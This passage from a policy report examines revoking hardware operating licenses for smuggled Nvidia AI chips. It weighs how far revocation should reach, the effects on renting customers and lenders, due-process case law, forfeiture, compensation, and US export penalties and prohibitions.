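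If the issuer revoked licenses by chip, it would deny licenses to the chips in the 74 missing servers. It could identify those chips without recovering anything from China. Investigators would have every chip in the 56 seized servers sign a challenge to prove its device ID, then cross those IDs off the manufacturer's list for the order. The remaining IDs would belong to the missing servers if the list was accurate and nobody had swapped parts. The seized chips shouldn't be on the revocation list as diverted, but they need no operating licenses while in storage.

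If licenses are revoked by shipment, the result depends on what counts as a shipment. Listing the whole order as one shipment covers all 130 servers. Listing each transaction separately matches the alleged diversion exactly for the first two, but the third includes eight servers that allegedly reached China and 56 that didn't.

Revoking licenses by owner is harder because more than one company could appear as the owner. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that Albatron, a Super Micro distributor whose chief executive is among the accused, placed the order for Flying Tiger. If the issuer's register named Albatron as the owner, revoking its licenses could stop servers it had bought for unrelated customers who are not accused.

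The best response would be to refuse licenses for the specific chips in the 74 servers and reject any license requests from Flying Tiger for the 56. If a court or prosecutor later releases the seized servers for sale, the issuer can license them to a verified buyer. Their history would be a reason to check the new owner carefully, but the chips would be no more dangerous than others of the same model.

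The decision would be much harder if Flying Tiger had installed the 56 servers in Taiwan and rented them to a hospital. The evidence against the company would be the same, but listing it as an owner would stop a lawful customer's work.

### Whether to refuse more than the diverted chips

The strongest argument for wider revocation is that the issuer may not know which chips are missing. The issuer often relies on the owner's records, which a dishonest owner can falsify. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) describes an allegation that two of the accused took unsuspecting colleagues to inspect a data center and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there. After a deception like that, an issuer would be unwise to trust the same people's list of the remaining chips.

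Wider revocation also puts pressure on the seller. Refusing to license a smuggled chip mainly harms the buyer, since the smuggler has already been paid. TNW has reported that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, nearly twice the American price. If an operator could also lose the use of its remaining chips, it would have more reason to guard them and keep accurate records.

Revoking the licenses for all of an owner's chips would put the least pressure on dedicated smugglers. A trading company that exists only to resell servers has no other chips to lose. The policy would be hardest on owners with mostly legitimate businesses, such as a large cloud operator that could lose thousands of other chips after one theft.

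Refusing the whole shipment would also give operators a reason to hide losses. Suppose thieves take 300 chips from the Malaysian operator. If the issuer refuses only those chips, the operator loses nothing more by reporting the theft. If the issuer refuses the whole shipment, the operator also loses the use of its remaining 1,700 chips, worth about $857,000 a week in rent. The operator might decide to keep quiet and hope nobody counts the servers. The issuer would then lose one of its best sources of device IDs, because an honest owner can often supply them faster than any investigator.

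The costs from the earlier threshold formula make the trade-off clearer. Refusing all 2,000 chips for a week stops 300 diverted chips and wrongly stops 1,700 legitimate ones. Even if the issuer is certain that 300 are missing, this is worthwhile only when

300 × M > 1,700 × W

with *M* and *W* counted per chip for one week. A missed diversion (*M*) has to be more than 5.7 times as costly as a wrongful refusal (*W*). Once an inventory identifies the 300, the issuer can refuse them alone, and stopping the others no longer prevents any known diversion.

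Restricting legitimate chips as well makes most sense as a temporary measure, such as provisional licenses for the whole shipment while inspectors count the chips. Permanently refusing to license any of an owner's chips makes sense only if the company is a front or is likely to divert more. If the aim is only to punish the owner, a fine does that without cutting off its customers.

### Customers who rent the chips

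A company that rents computing power may never see the device IDs or export papers of the chips it uses. Reflection AI, for example, relied on outside providers to repair servers and fix network problems. A similar customer could lose a training run because its provider had diverted chips at another site.

The effect depends on the customer's work. A training job can resume from a checkpoint if enough connected chips are available elsewhere. A live service may have only minutes before people notice. If a hospital rents chips for software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, losing them may cause no delay as long as a second copy is running in another building. Without a second copy, doctors have to find the urgent cases themselves. A public agency has fewer options if the law requires it to keep citizens' data in the country and no other local provider has free chips.

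Services should already be able to handle a few license refusals, because they have to handle hardware failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, and many of those faults need repair by the supplier. In a later stage of Reflection AI's training, about 80% of the job's resources generated answers rather than updating the model, and software could replace failed chips among those resources without restarting the whole job. Across the whole job, the software automatically resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures.

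Automatic replacement only works if there are spare chips to take over the work. Refusing licenses for all of an owner's chips would disable the spares along with the chips in use, so a provider that can easily handle losing 2% of its chips could still fail completely. For customers, how many chips a revocation covers matters more than whether some chips have stopped.

If the issuer never refused to license chips that ran medical software, a dishonest operator could keep its suspect chips licensed by running a hospital's work on them. The issuer should protect the hospital's service by giving the hospital time and help to move its work elsewhere, without promising that the chips will stay on.

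### Ways to limit the harm

Advance notice takes little effort and can prevent a lot of disruption. Suppose the issuer refuses to renew the licenses for 100 of the 6,144 chips in a training job, and those licenses expire at different times over 6.8 days. Without warning, the job would stop about every 98 minutes on average. If each stop took an hour to recover from, the job would lose most of the week. With a list of the device IDs and stopping times, the operator could replace all 100 chips in one planned restart and lose about an hour.

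Advance notice makes sense for chips still at their authorized site. A smuggler's customer shouldn't get it, since a warning would only help them finish their most valuable work first. An operator that has already diverted some chips might respond to notice by shipping out the rest, so the issuer should check the locations of the remaining chips more often during the notice period.

Customers may need more than a few days to move. A small service can often restart elsewhere once its data has been copied, but there may be no other data center available for a job that needs thousands of connected chips. The issuer could base the deadline on the work involved and ask customers, not just the suspected operator, how long they need. It should still set a final date, as with any provisional license.

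Provisional licenses can provide this time, but they can't reserve a chip for medical work, because a license in Petrie's design covers any kind of computing. Cloud software also moves jobs between chips, so the hospital's work may run on chips with different device IDs tomorrow. The operator would have to keep that work on designated chips and let someone check that it was there. The issuer should also leave each chip a reserve license in case it loses its current one when the server's power is cut for repairs.

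O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder option of slowing the chip down. This might suit a chip working alone, but it could disrupt a training job because every other chip has to wait for the slow one, which may give no error message to explain the delay. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which slow components affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by about 35% on average. If the chip stopped completely instead, the operator could replace it and continue the job.

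Replacement chips work well if they are already in the data center. Arfeen and colleagues estimate that a job using 32,000 chips in groups of 64 would need about 2,500 spares to maintain full capacity through ordinary failures. Few operators would pay for another large reserve in case of revocation. New chips from abroad may need an export license, and the chip license issuer would have to register their device IDs. Testing adds more delay, since Reflection AI, for example, tests new or repaired servers for at least two hours before using them. Sending more chips to an operator suspected of diverting the last ones would also make little sense. Renting replacement capacity from another provider would help the customer without rewarding the operator.

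If the issuer distrusts the operator but has verified the chips, a trusted company could take over the data center. The issuer would register that company as the new operator and keep signing licenses, so customers could stay on the same machines. This would protect hospitals and large training jobs better than any plan that requires them to move. But it would be the slowest remedy to arrange, because the new company would need legal authority, trained staff and access to the building. In Malaysia the handover might need an export license, so officials would have to approve suitable operators in advance for a takeover to be useful in an emergency.

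## Notice, appeal and protection for innocent owners

The company that runs a chip often doesn't own it outright. In the Malaysian case, a leasing company might own the servers, and a bank might have the right to seize them if the leasing company defaulted on its loan. If the issuer refuses to license the chips, both could lose money over a diversion they knew nothing about.

### Who has an interest in a revoked chip

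| Who | What a refusal costs them | What might show that they are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer | The use of the chip or its resale price | Accurate inventories and a prompt report of any loss |
| Later buyer in good faith | The price they paid | A dated reply from the issuer saying the chip was clear |
| Lessor | Rent, and the chip's value when the lease ends | Checks on the customer and a lease that forbids moving the chip |
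| Lender | Its security if the borrower stops paying | Loan records showing that it had no control over the chip |
| Theft victim | Little until they recover the chip | A police report that matches the device IDs |

A theft victim usually wants the issuer to refuse to renew the stolen chip's license, because this makes the chip less useful to the thief. If the victim recovers the chip, they need it licensed again.

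Whether a good-faith buyer owns a diverted chip depends partly on how the seller got it. Under US sales law, a thief can't pass on ownership even to an honest buyer, but someone who obtained goods by fraud often can. An honest buyer might therefore own a chip that a front company bought with a false end-user certificate. The buyer may still be barred from using it, because the EAR prohibit people from selling, using, financing or servicing an item if they know an export violation has occurred in connection with it. A notice from the issuer could give the buyer, or its bank, that knowledge.

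Lending against AI chips is already a large business. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan for Nvidia equipment to serve Meta, with the chips as collateral (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*). Its $2.6 billion loan from August runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). In that loan's last two years, repayment may depend on whether the chips can still earn money. Leases can be even larger, and Cape Fear Advisors put one SpaceX chip lease at up to $51.3 billion (2026, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*).

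A lender may expect to take over the chips after a default. Lenders to the AI company xAI, for example, can take over its Colossus cluster and rent it out until they recover their money, according to McNulty's *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (2026). That right would be worth little if the issuer had refused to license the chips. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported that banks and investors already value chips and their infrastructure lower than Nvidia does. The risk of revocation could reduce their estimates further.

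Lenders and lessors should therefore be able to register their interest in a chip and receive copies of any notice. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current user, but it does not mention recording lenders or lessors.

### The Mathews test and the Ralls case

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to take property "without due process of law." In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court gave three factors for deciding what procedure this requires:

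1. **The private interest.** If an eight-chip server costs $500,000, the 300 missing chips are worth nearly $19 million.
2. **The risk of error, and how much another safeguard would reduce it.** In the earlier fleet of 100,000 chips, a second, independent test would reduce wrongful refusals from 980 to about 10.
3. **The government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.** Waiting a week for the second test would give 1,900 diverted chips about 319,000 more chip-hours.

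The Court did not give a formula for combining these factors. In *Mathews* it let the government stop benefits before a full hearing, partly because recipients could see the evidence and reply in writing first. A recipient who later won would receive back payments. An issuer could likewise allow a quick written exchange before refusal and hold a fuller hearing afterwards.

The closest case involving national security is *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four Oregon wind-farm companies in 2012. After a review by CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign investments, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had met officials and submitted evidence, but it didn't know which facts it needed to rebut.

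The D.C. Circuit (2014) ruled that the government had violated due process. Ralls should have received at least notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, though the government could withhold classified evidence. The court required this procedure even though it wasn't sure that a reply would have changed the President's mind. It did not review whether the wind farms were a security threat.

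Under *Ralls*, an American chip owner would probably be entitled to see the unclassified inspection report before the issuer made a lasting decision to refuse renewal. However, winning a similar case might not restart the chip, because the court ordered the government to give Ralls the procedure it had been denied but didn't cancel the President's order.

Gent (2016), in the *Oregon Law Review*, argues that the court's decision misapplied *Mathews* and disrupted the usual deference to the government on national security. Gent also discusses over-classification. If officials only have to disclose unclassified evidence, they have a reason to classify more evidence, which would leave a chip owner with very little to respond to.

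### Whether refusing renewal takes property

An issuer could argue that it hasn't taken anything, because it promised a week of operation and delivered it, and the owner still has the chip. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected a claim for compensation over the cancellation of court-ordered holds on Iranian assets, because the holds depended on licenses that the government could revoke at any time.

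*American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004) also helps the issuer. A company had prepared a large ship to fish in US waters, and Congress then canceled its permits. A federal appeals court denied compensation because owning the ship didn't include a right to fish in those waters.

The owner could reply that the ship could still sail, fish elsewhere or be sold as a ship, whereas a chip without a license is nearly worthless everywhere. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit also rejected the argument that a known risk of government action made the company's ownership too uncertain to protect. The court distinguished Ralls's full ownership of the wind-farm companies from the revocable interest in *Dames & Moore*.

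A chip owner has both kinds of interest, because it owns the hardware outright and holds a temporary permission to run it. The claim would be stronger for chips bought before operating licenses existed. Petrie's firmware design could add a license requirement to those chips later, which would take away an ability to compute that came with the purchase. A buyer who knew the chip needed weekly licenses would find it harder to argue that the purchase included an unlimited right to run it.

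The owner's claim to a fair procedure is probably stronger than its claim to compensation. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a college teacher employed on a series of one-year contracts could still have a protected interest in the job if the college's rules and practices amounted to a promise of continued employment. An owner has a similar argument if the issuer's rules require it to renew a license unless it finds diversion or another listed ground. An issuer could weaken that argument by reserving the right to refuse renewal for any reason, but few lenders would accept chips as collateral on those terms.

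### Owners outside the United States

The operator in Malaysia may not be able to use these constitutional arguments. In 1999, the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States had no constitutional rights. In 2020, the Supreme Court repeated in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* that foreign citizens outside US territory don't have rights under the Constitution.

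A foreign owner with American assets or offices has a better argument for notice and a chance to reply. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit held that an Iranian opposition group with a US presence and an interest in a small bank account was entitled to both. But a Malaysian company whose only connection to the US is a supply contract with an American manufacturer might not qualify.

As a result, an American bank that lent money against the chips might be able to claim due process even though the Malaysian company that owned them couldn't. Congress could avoid this by giving the same statutory rights to every registered owner, lessor and lender, wherever they are.

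The owner's legal options also depend on who refuses the license. The Fifth Amendment restricts the government, so if a manufacturer refused on its own initiative, the owner would mostly have to rely on the sales contract and consumer or commercial law. If the manufacturer was following a government order, the owner could challenge the order. A Malaysian co-issuer would have to follow Malaysian law, including the constitutional rule that people may be deprived of property only in accordance with law.

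### What the export control exemption removes

Most US agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires public comment on many rules and lets people challenge arbitrary decisions in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of it. The exemption (50 U.S.C. § 4821) covers the APA's rules on public comment, formal hearings, licenses and judicial review, with exceptions for certain civil penalties.

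The exemption means that an owner couldn't rely on two important APA rules on licenses. The first usually requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it revokes a license. The second keeps a license for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applied on time. Applied to operating licenses, the second rule would come close to requiring provisional licenses.

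An owner could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but these claims are harder to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its addition to the Entity List. The D.C. Circuit held that the company couldn't sue under the APA and was unlikely to win on its claim that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers.

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would apply the same APA exemption to the chip security rules it creates, so an owner couldn't use the APA to challenge a decision as arbitrary. The Commerce Department would still have to seek public feedback on the rules. The amendment also adopts the 2018 law's confidentiality section, which lets BIS keep export license applications and enforcement records from the public. An owner might therefore not be able to get the case file through a freedom-of-information request.

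*Ralls* suggests that the exemption wouldn't block a due process claim. The law in that case provided that the President's actions "shall not be subject to judicial review," but the court still heard a challenge to the procedure because Congress hadn't clearly barred such challenges. The amendment's wording is weaker, since it bars review under the APA but not every lawsuit.

The amendment may not become law in this form. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three chip bills being considered for the annual defense bill. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December 2026.

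### Which BIS decisions an owner can appeal

The usual route is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, which lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. Several important decisions have separate routes:

| BIS decision | Who hears the challenge | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an export license, and most other administrative actions | The Under Secretary | The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the notice; the decision comes within "a reasonable time" |
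| Temporary denial order | An administrative law judge makes a recommendation and the Under Secretary decides | The company can appeal at any time; the judge has 10 working days and the Under Secretary another five |
| Keeping a company on the Entity List | A committee of several agencies | The company can request removal at any time, but can't appeal the result under Part 756 |
| Civil penalty | An administrative law judge, then the Under Secretary | Depends on the hearing |

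If BIS refused an operating license and wrote no special rules, the owner would probably have to appeal under Part 756, which would be poorly suited to the case. The Under Secretary can refuse a hearing, and an appeal doesn't pause the refusal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. A chip with one license in use and one waiting would stop within 13.6 days, but the appeal has no fixed deadline. The Under Secretary also runs BIS, the agency whose refusal the owner is challenging, and the Under Secretary's decision is final within BIS.

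Appeals against temporary denial orders are much quicker, taking about three weeks. Even so, the chip would stop running before a decision unless the issuer supplied provisional licenses.

### How civil forfeiture protects innocent owners

Civil forfeiture lets the government take ownership of property because of its connection to a violation. The Export Control Reform Act allows it for property that officials seize and refers to the procedures in federal forfeiture law. In most federal civil forfeitures, the government has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. An owner can then keep the property by proving its own innocence to the same standard.

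Someone who owned the property at the time of the violation has to show that they didn't know about the illegal conduct, or that they did everything reasonable to stop it after finding out. Someone who acquired the property later has to show that they paid for it and had no reasonable cause to believe the government could take it. The law counts lessors and lenders with a recorded security interest as owners, but not ordinary creditors.

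These protections don't cover forfeitures under customs law or under an older statute on illegal exports, which the government could use against smuggled goods. The Constitution doesn't protect innocent owners in those cases either, since the Supreme Court held in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) that a state could take a car that a woman owned jointly with her husband, even though she hadn't known he would use it for a crime.

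Forfeiture can also be slow. The government generally has up to 60 days after a seizure to send notice, the owner then gets at least 35 days to file a claim, and the government has another 90 days to go to court or return the property. An owner who took 35 days to file could wait 185 days for the court case to begin. At the earlier rental price of $3 an hour, that wait would cost more than $13,000 per chip. The law lets some owners ask for their property back during the case if their hardship outweighs the risk that the property will disappear. A provisional license could serve the same purpose.

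An operating-license scheme should copy the innocent-owner defense, except that a lender's innocence shouldn't be enough to get a diverted chip licensed. In a forfeiture case, innocence can be a reason to return the property, but a diverted chip may still be with an unauthorized user. The issuer should let the lender recover the chip and transfer it to an authorized user, and promise to license it there. A lender who can't recover the chip would need to claim against the borrower or an insurer.

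### The Kadi judgments

European courts have demanded more of governments that rely on secret evidence. In 2001, a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze because the EU hadn't disclosed the evidence or given him a proper chance to respond. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

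The court accepted that the EU didn't have to warn Kadi beforehand, since a warning would have let him move the money. But the EU had to give reasons at the time of the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen, and he sued again. In 2013, the Court of Justice held that if a person challenges a freeze, the EU has to prove at least one sufficient reason for it. A court can examine secret evidence and decide whether keeping it secret is justified. If the authorities won't show the court the evidence, the court has to decide the case using only what they have disclosed.

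*Ralls* requires the US government to disclose its unclassified evidence, but *Kadi* goes further and requires the authorities to prove that their reasons are true. Mr. Kadi could bring his case in the EU without being an EU citizen, whereas a foreign owner's nationality and location can prevent a constitutional claim in the United States. The comparison isn't exact, because his frozen assets were in the EU and the Malaysian operator's chips are outside the United States. If an EU authority were one of the issuers, *Kadi* would be a good guide to what EU courts might expect.

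### A procedure with time limits

The following procedure fits within the 30 days of provisional licenses suggested earlier. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and provisional license | Day 0 | The issuer tells the owner and any registered lessor or lender which device IDs are in question and why, and starts signing licenses that last three days |
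| Summary of evidence | Day 2 | They receive the unclassified evidence and a summary of anything secret |
| Reply | Day 10 | Each can send documents, propose a test of the chip and explain its own role |
| Independent decision | Day 15 | Someone who did not work on the investigation decides and gives written reasons |
| Appeal | Day 20 | An owner who appeals by this date can ask to keep the provisional licenses |
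| Appeal decision | Day 30 | A panel outside the issuer confirms or reverses the decision |
| Reinstatement | Within an hour of a successful reply or appeal | The issuer clears the entry and signs a normal license as soon as the chip requests one |
| Compensation | 60 days after a finding of error | The issuer pays a standard amount, and the owner can claim more with proof |

An owner who misses the day-20 deadline could still appeal until day 60, but would not have a provisional license in the meantime. This would help a lender who learns of the refusal late. After the panel's decision, the owner should be able to go to court.

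The Commerce Department should be able to find an independent decision-maker without a new court, because the U.S. Code already lets it use administrative law judges from other agencies for its proceedings. The appeal panel would also need someone who understands attestation and location verification, since many cases will depend on whether a test result is reliable.

The issuer could immediately refuse to license the 40 chips that investigators recovered abroad and offer a hearing afterwards, instead of giving them provisional licenses like other suspected chips. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) supports this approach. New York had suspended a horse trainer's license after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing but required a prompt one afterwards.

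The operator should have only a few days to account for each of the 260 missing chips, less time than for chips still at the data center. If thieves have the missing chips, a provisional license gives them more computing without helping the operator. Running all 300 chips for 30 days would supply 216,000 chip-hours, worth $648,000 in rent. If the operator can't account for a chip in time, the issuer should end its provisional license, and the rest of the procedure should continue with the chip off.

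### Chips that disappear after a notice

Notice is riskier when a suspected operator still has the chips. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a leased yacht without prior notice because someone could have moved or hidden it. The leasing company lost the yacht even though it hadn't known that marijuana was on board. In 1993 the Court held that the government must usually give notice and a hearing before seizing a house, because a house can't be moved.

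An operator could move its chips after receiving notice, but the licensing scheme reduces the benefit of doing so. Even if the operator flies the chips to another country that day, they stop working when their provisional licenses run out. In the embedded design, unplugging them also erases their remaining allowance. The issuer could require a signed, timed reply from the authorized site before granting each new provisional license. A chip that left the site would then run for at most three more days, unless it had older licenses in storage.

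This protection fails if the new owner has the equipment to defeat the licensing hardware, because refusing a license later would not stop the chip. If the issuer has specific evidence of this risk, it would be safer to ask local police to secure the chips before sending the notice. The US government can't order police in Malaysia to do this, so the issuer may have to choose between warning the operator first and refusing the license first.

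### Answering evidence the owner can't see

Suppose an intelligence agency reports that 50 of the operator's chips are in Shanghai, and publishing the report would expose an informant. The issuer might be able to disclose the 50 device IDs and the claimed location without revealing who supplied them. The operator could then send cryptographic challenges to the chips at its data center while an inspector watches. Valid signed replies over a direct cable would be strong evidence against the report.

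Some secret evidence is easier to answer here than in *Kadi*, because a chip's location can be tested, while the accusations in *Kadi* concerned Kadi's links to people and organizations. But testing the chip doesn't help if the secret allegation is that a Chinese company controls the operator through a hidden shareholder, and a one-line summary may not identify that shareholder.

For those cases, the panel could appoint an advocate with security clearance to examine the secret evidence and argue for the owner. The advocate might notice a mistranslated name or a source with a grudge, but usually couldn't ask the owner about the evidence. Part 756 already lets the government submit classified evidence to a court without showing it to the other side. The panel should have the same access as the court, and should be able to overturn a refusal if the issuer won't show it the evidence.

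### Paying for mistakes

Current US law would give most wrongly refused owners little money, so compensating them would require a separate rule. An owner claiming that the government took its property would have to overcome the argument that the license was temporary. A foreign owner would also have to show that its own country lets Americans bring similar claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many lawsuits over government negligence, excludes claims arising in a foreign country.

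The simplest rule would be for the issuer to pay the owner market rent for the time the chip was off, less any savings on electricity. At $3 per chip per hour, the owner of 50 chips that were wrongly off for 17 days would receive $61,200 before that deduction. The owner could claim more if it could prove that the refusal had interrupted a training job or caused it to default on a loan. A lender should be paid only for its own losses, so that the issuer doesn't pay twice for the same chip.

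Compensation would also give the issuer a reason to be careful. In the fleet of 100,000, two weeks' standard compensation for the 980 wrongly refused chips would cost about $988,000, or nearly $10 for every chip in the fleet. Refusing only after two independent tests would reduce the total to about $10,000, or 10 cents per chip. A small licensing fee could cover that, although owners with clean records might object to paying for the issuer's mistakes.

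Owners who caused the error shouldn't be compensated for it. For example, an operator who ignores two notices, or gives an inspector a false inventory, shouldn't receive rent for the resulting delay. A lender who had no control over the inventory should still be able to claim compensation. Reinstatement shouldn't depend on the owner's behavior. If an authorized user has the chip and there is no current ground for refusal, the issuer should license it and leave any penalty to export law.

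## How revocation fits with export enforcement and penalties

Once investigators know where the diverted chips went, the US government can use export law against the people and companies involved. It can block their next shipment, fine them or send them to prison. But the chips keep working for whoever has them unless officials physically recover them.

### What the existing tools do

| Tool | Target | What it does | Effect on a chip already abroad |
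|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending or revoking an export license | Companies using that export license | Stops further shipments under it | It keeps working |
| Temporary denial order | A named company or person | Cuts them off from goods covered by the EAR for up to 180 days, which BIS can extend | It keeps working, though using it may break the order |
| Entity List entry | A foreign company or address | Makes suppliers apply for an export license, which BIS will usually refuse | It keeps working |
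| Civil fine | Whoever broke the rules | Costs up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | It keeps working |
| Prosecution | People and companies | Can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each willful export violation | It keeps working |
| Seizure or forfeiture | The goods | Gives the government possession or ownership | The user loses it, but only if officials can reach it |

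BIS can suspend or revoke an export license without notice. In the Malaysian case, that would be a sensible first step if the operator were still waiting for more chips, but it would do nothing about the 300 that are missing.

An Entity List entry similarly restricts new supplies but lets a company keep what it already has. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one round of 46 such additions, two of them in Malaysia, for reasons that included diverting American goods to Russia.

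A listed company can also buy through a new subsidiary. BIS tried to close this gap with *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. It then suspended the rule for a year. The suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extends it. Refusing an operating license avoids part of this problem because the refusal applies to the chip, regardless of which company owns it.

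### How large the penalties can be

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 (adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. For expensive hardware, the second limit is much higher. If the 300 missing chips cost nearly $19 million, the maximum fine for selling them unlawfully would be about $37.5 million.

Prosecutors can add other charges to an export violation. Smuggling carries up to 10 years in prison and money laundering up to 20, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). A court can fine a company up to twice what it gained from the offense. BIS can also bar a convicted person from exporting for up to 10 years.

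Prison sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China illegally (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). A bill pending in Congress would quadruple the maximum fines (Morgan Lewis, *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers*, 2026).

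### Four other smuggling cases

The Super Micro case is the largest of the recent US prosecutions, but several others follow the same pattern of false paperwork and shipment through Southeast Asia. In the earliest of the four cases, the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* accuses the California company ALX Solutions of mislabeling a December 2024 shipment of chips that needed an export license for China. PC Gamer's *Alleged three-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars* describes the suspected route.

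The Florida defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that never handled real estate. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes buyers in a Houston case who allegedly claimed that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no export license. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) covers the newest case, against Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer seller called EarthMade.

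| Case | Hardware | Value | Alleged route to China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | High-end AI chips | Tens of millions of dollars | Malaysia | Two people arrested in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s delivered; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s intercepted | More than $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged in November 2025 |
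| Houston | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | US warehouses, then directly or through Hong Kong | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; trial in the related case postponed in June 2026 |
| EarthMade | Servers with controlled chips | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations.

The Florida case shows the limits of forfeiture most clearly. Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s that law enforcement stopped from reaching China, but not of the 400 A100s that allegedly arrived there, where an American court order would be very hard to enforce. If the chips had needed operating licenses, the issuer could have refused to renew the licenses for the 400 A100s as soon as it had their device IDs.

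An issuer that waited for an indictment would have waited even longer in the Lui case than in the Houston case. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024 and that the grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026. A license renewed weekly would have come up for renewal more than 90 times between the last alleged shipment and the indictment.

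Some warning signs could have justified a query much earlier. EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. A shipping company has little obvious use for that many AI servers, so an issuer could have asked who would run them.

### General Prohibition Ten

The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. The first covers exporting controlled goods without a required export license, and the Department of Justice cites it in *United States of America v. Benlin Yuan* (2025), a criminal complaint from the Houston case. The tenth can bar even a good-faith buyer from using a diverted chip.

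General Prohibition Ten bars people from selling, moving, storing, financing, using or otherwise servicing an item covered by the EAR when they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. No license exception overrides this prohibition.

The prohibition creates a legal duty but can't disable a chip. A smuggler's customer in China can ignore that duty, but an American manufacturer that signs operating licenses can't safely do so.

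### Whether signing a renewal would break it

Suppose the manufacturer issues the licenses and receives a renewal request for one of the 40 chips that investigators found in the foreign server hall. The EAR covers the chip, and the manufacturer knows that someone has moved it unlawfully. The remaining question is whether signing a license counts as one of the prohibited acts.

The manufacturer could argue that signing a chip's license file doesn't count as servicing the chip. BIS's standard denial order defines servicing as installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. Signing a file on a computer in California isn't obviously any of these, and courts tend to read unclear criminal rules in the defendant's favor.

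There are three good objections to using that narrow definition here. General Prohibition Ten doesn't contain it. The prohibition also covers servicing an item "in whole or in part." Finally, a chip that can't compute without a license arguably needs that license more than a repair.

Sending the license abroad might itself also be an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export, provided the foreign user doesn't receive code, controlled technology or a software license key. This suggests that sending a key could change how BIS treats the transaction. In December 2024, BIS also clarified its controls on software keys that unlock hardware or renew permission to use it. An operating license does both, but BIS has not ruled on operating licenses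 for AI chips.

The Export Administration Regulations prohibit helping someone else violate them. If the person holding a chip knows it was smuggled, using it breaks General Prohibition Ten, and a manufacturer that continued to license the chip would be making that use possible.

Signing a renewal for a chip known to be diverted would therefore probably be illegal without permission from BIS. A careful manufacturer would refuse even if its lawyers were unsure whether signing was illegal, because it would gain almost nothing from signing and could face prosecution.

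The law is harder to apply to chips that are only suspected of having been diverted. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, but the rules don't set a percentage. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip fleet, a chip that failed the first test had a 66% chance of having been diverted. If BIS considered that a high probability, a manufacturer could break the law by signing the provisional license that gives the owner time to respond.

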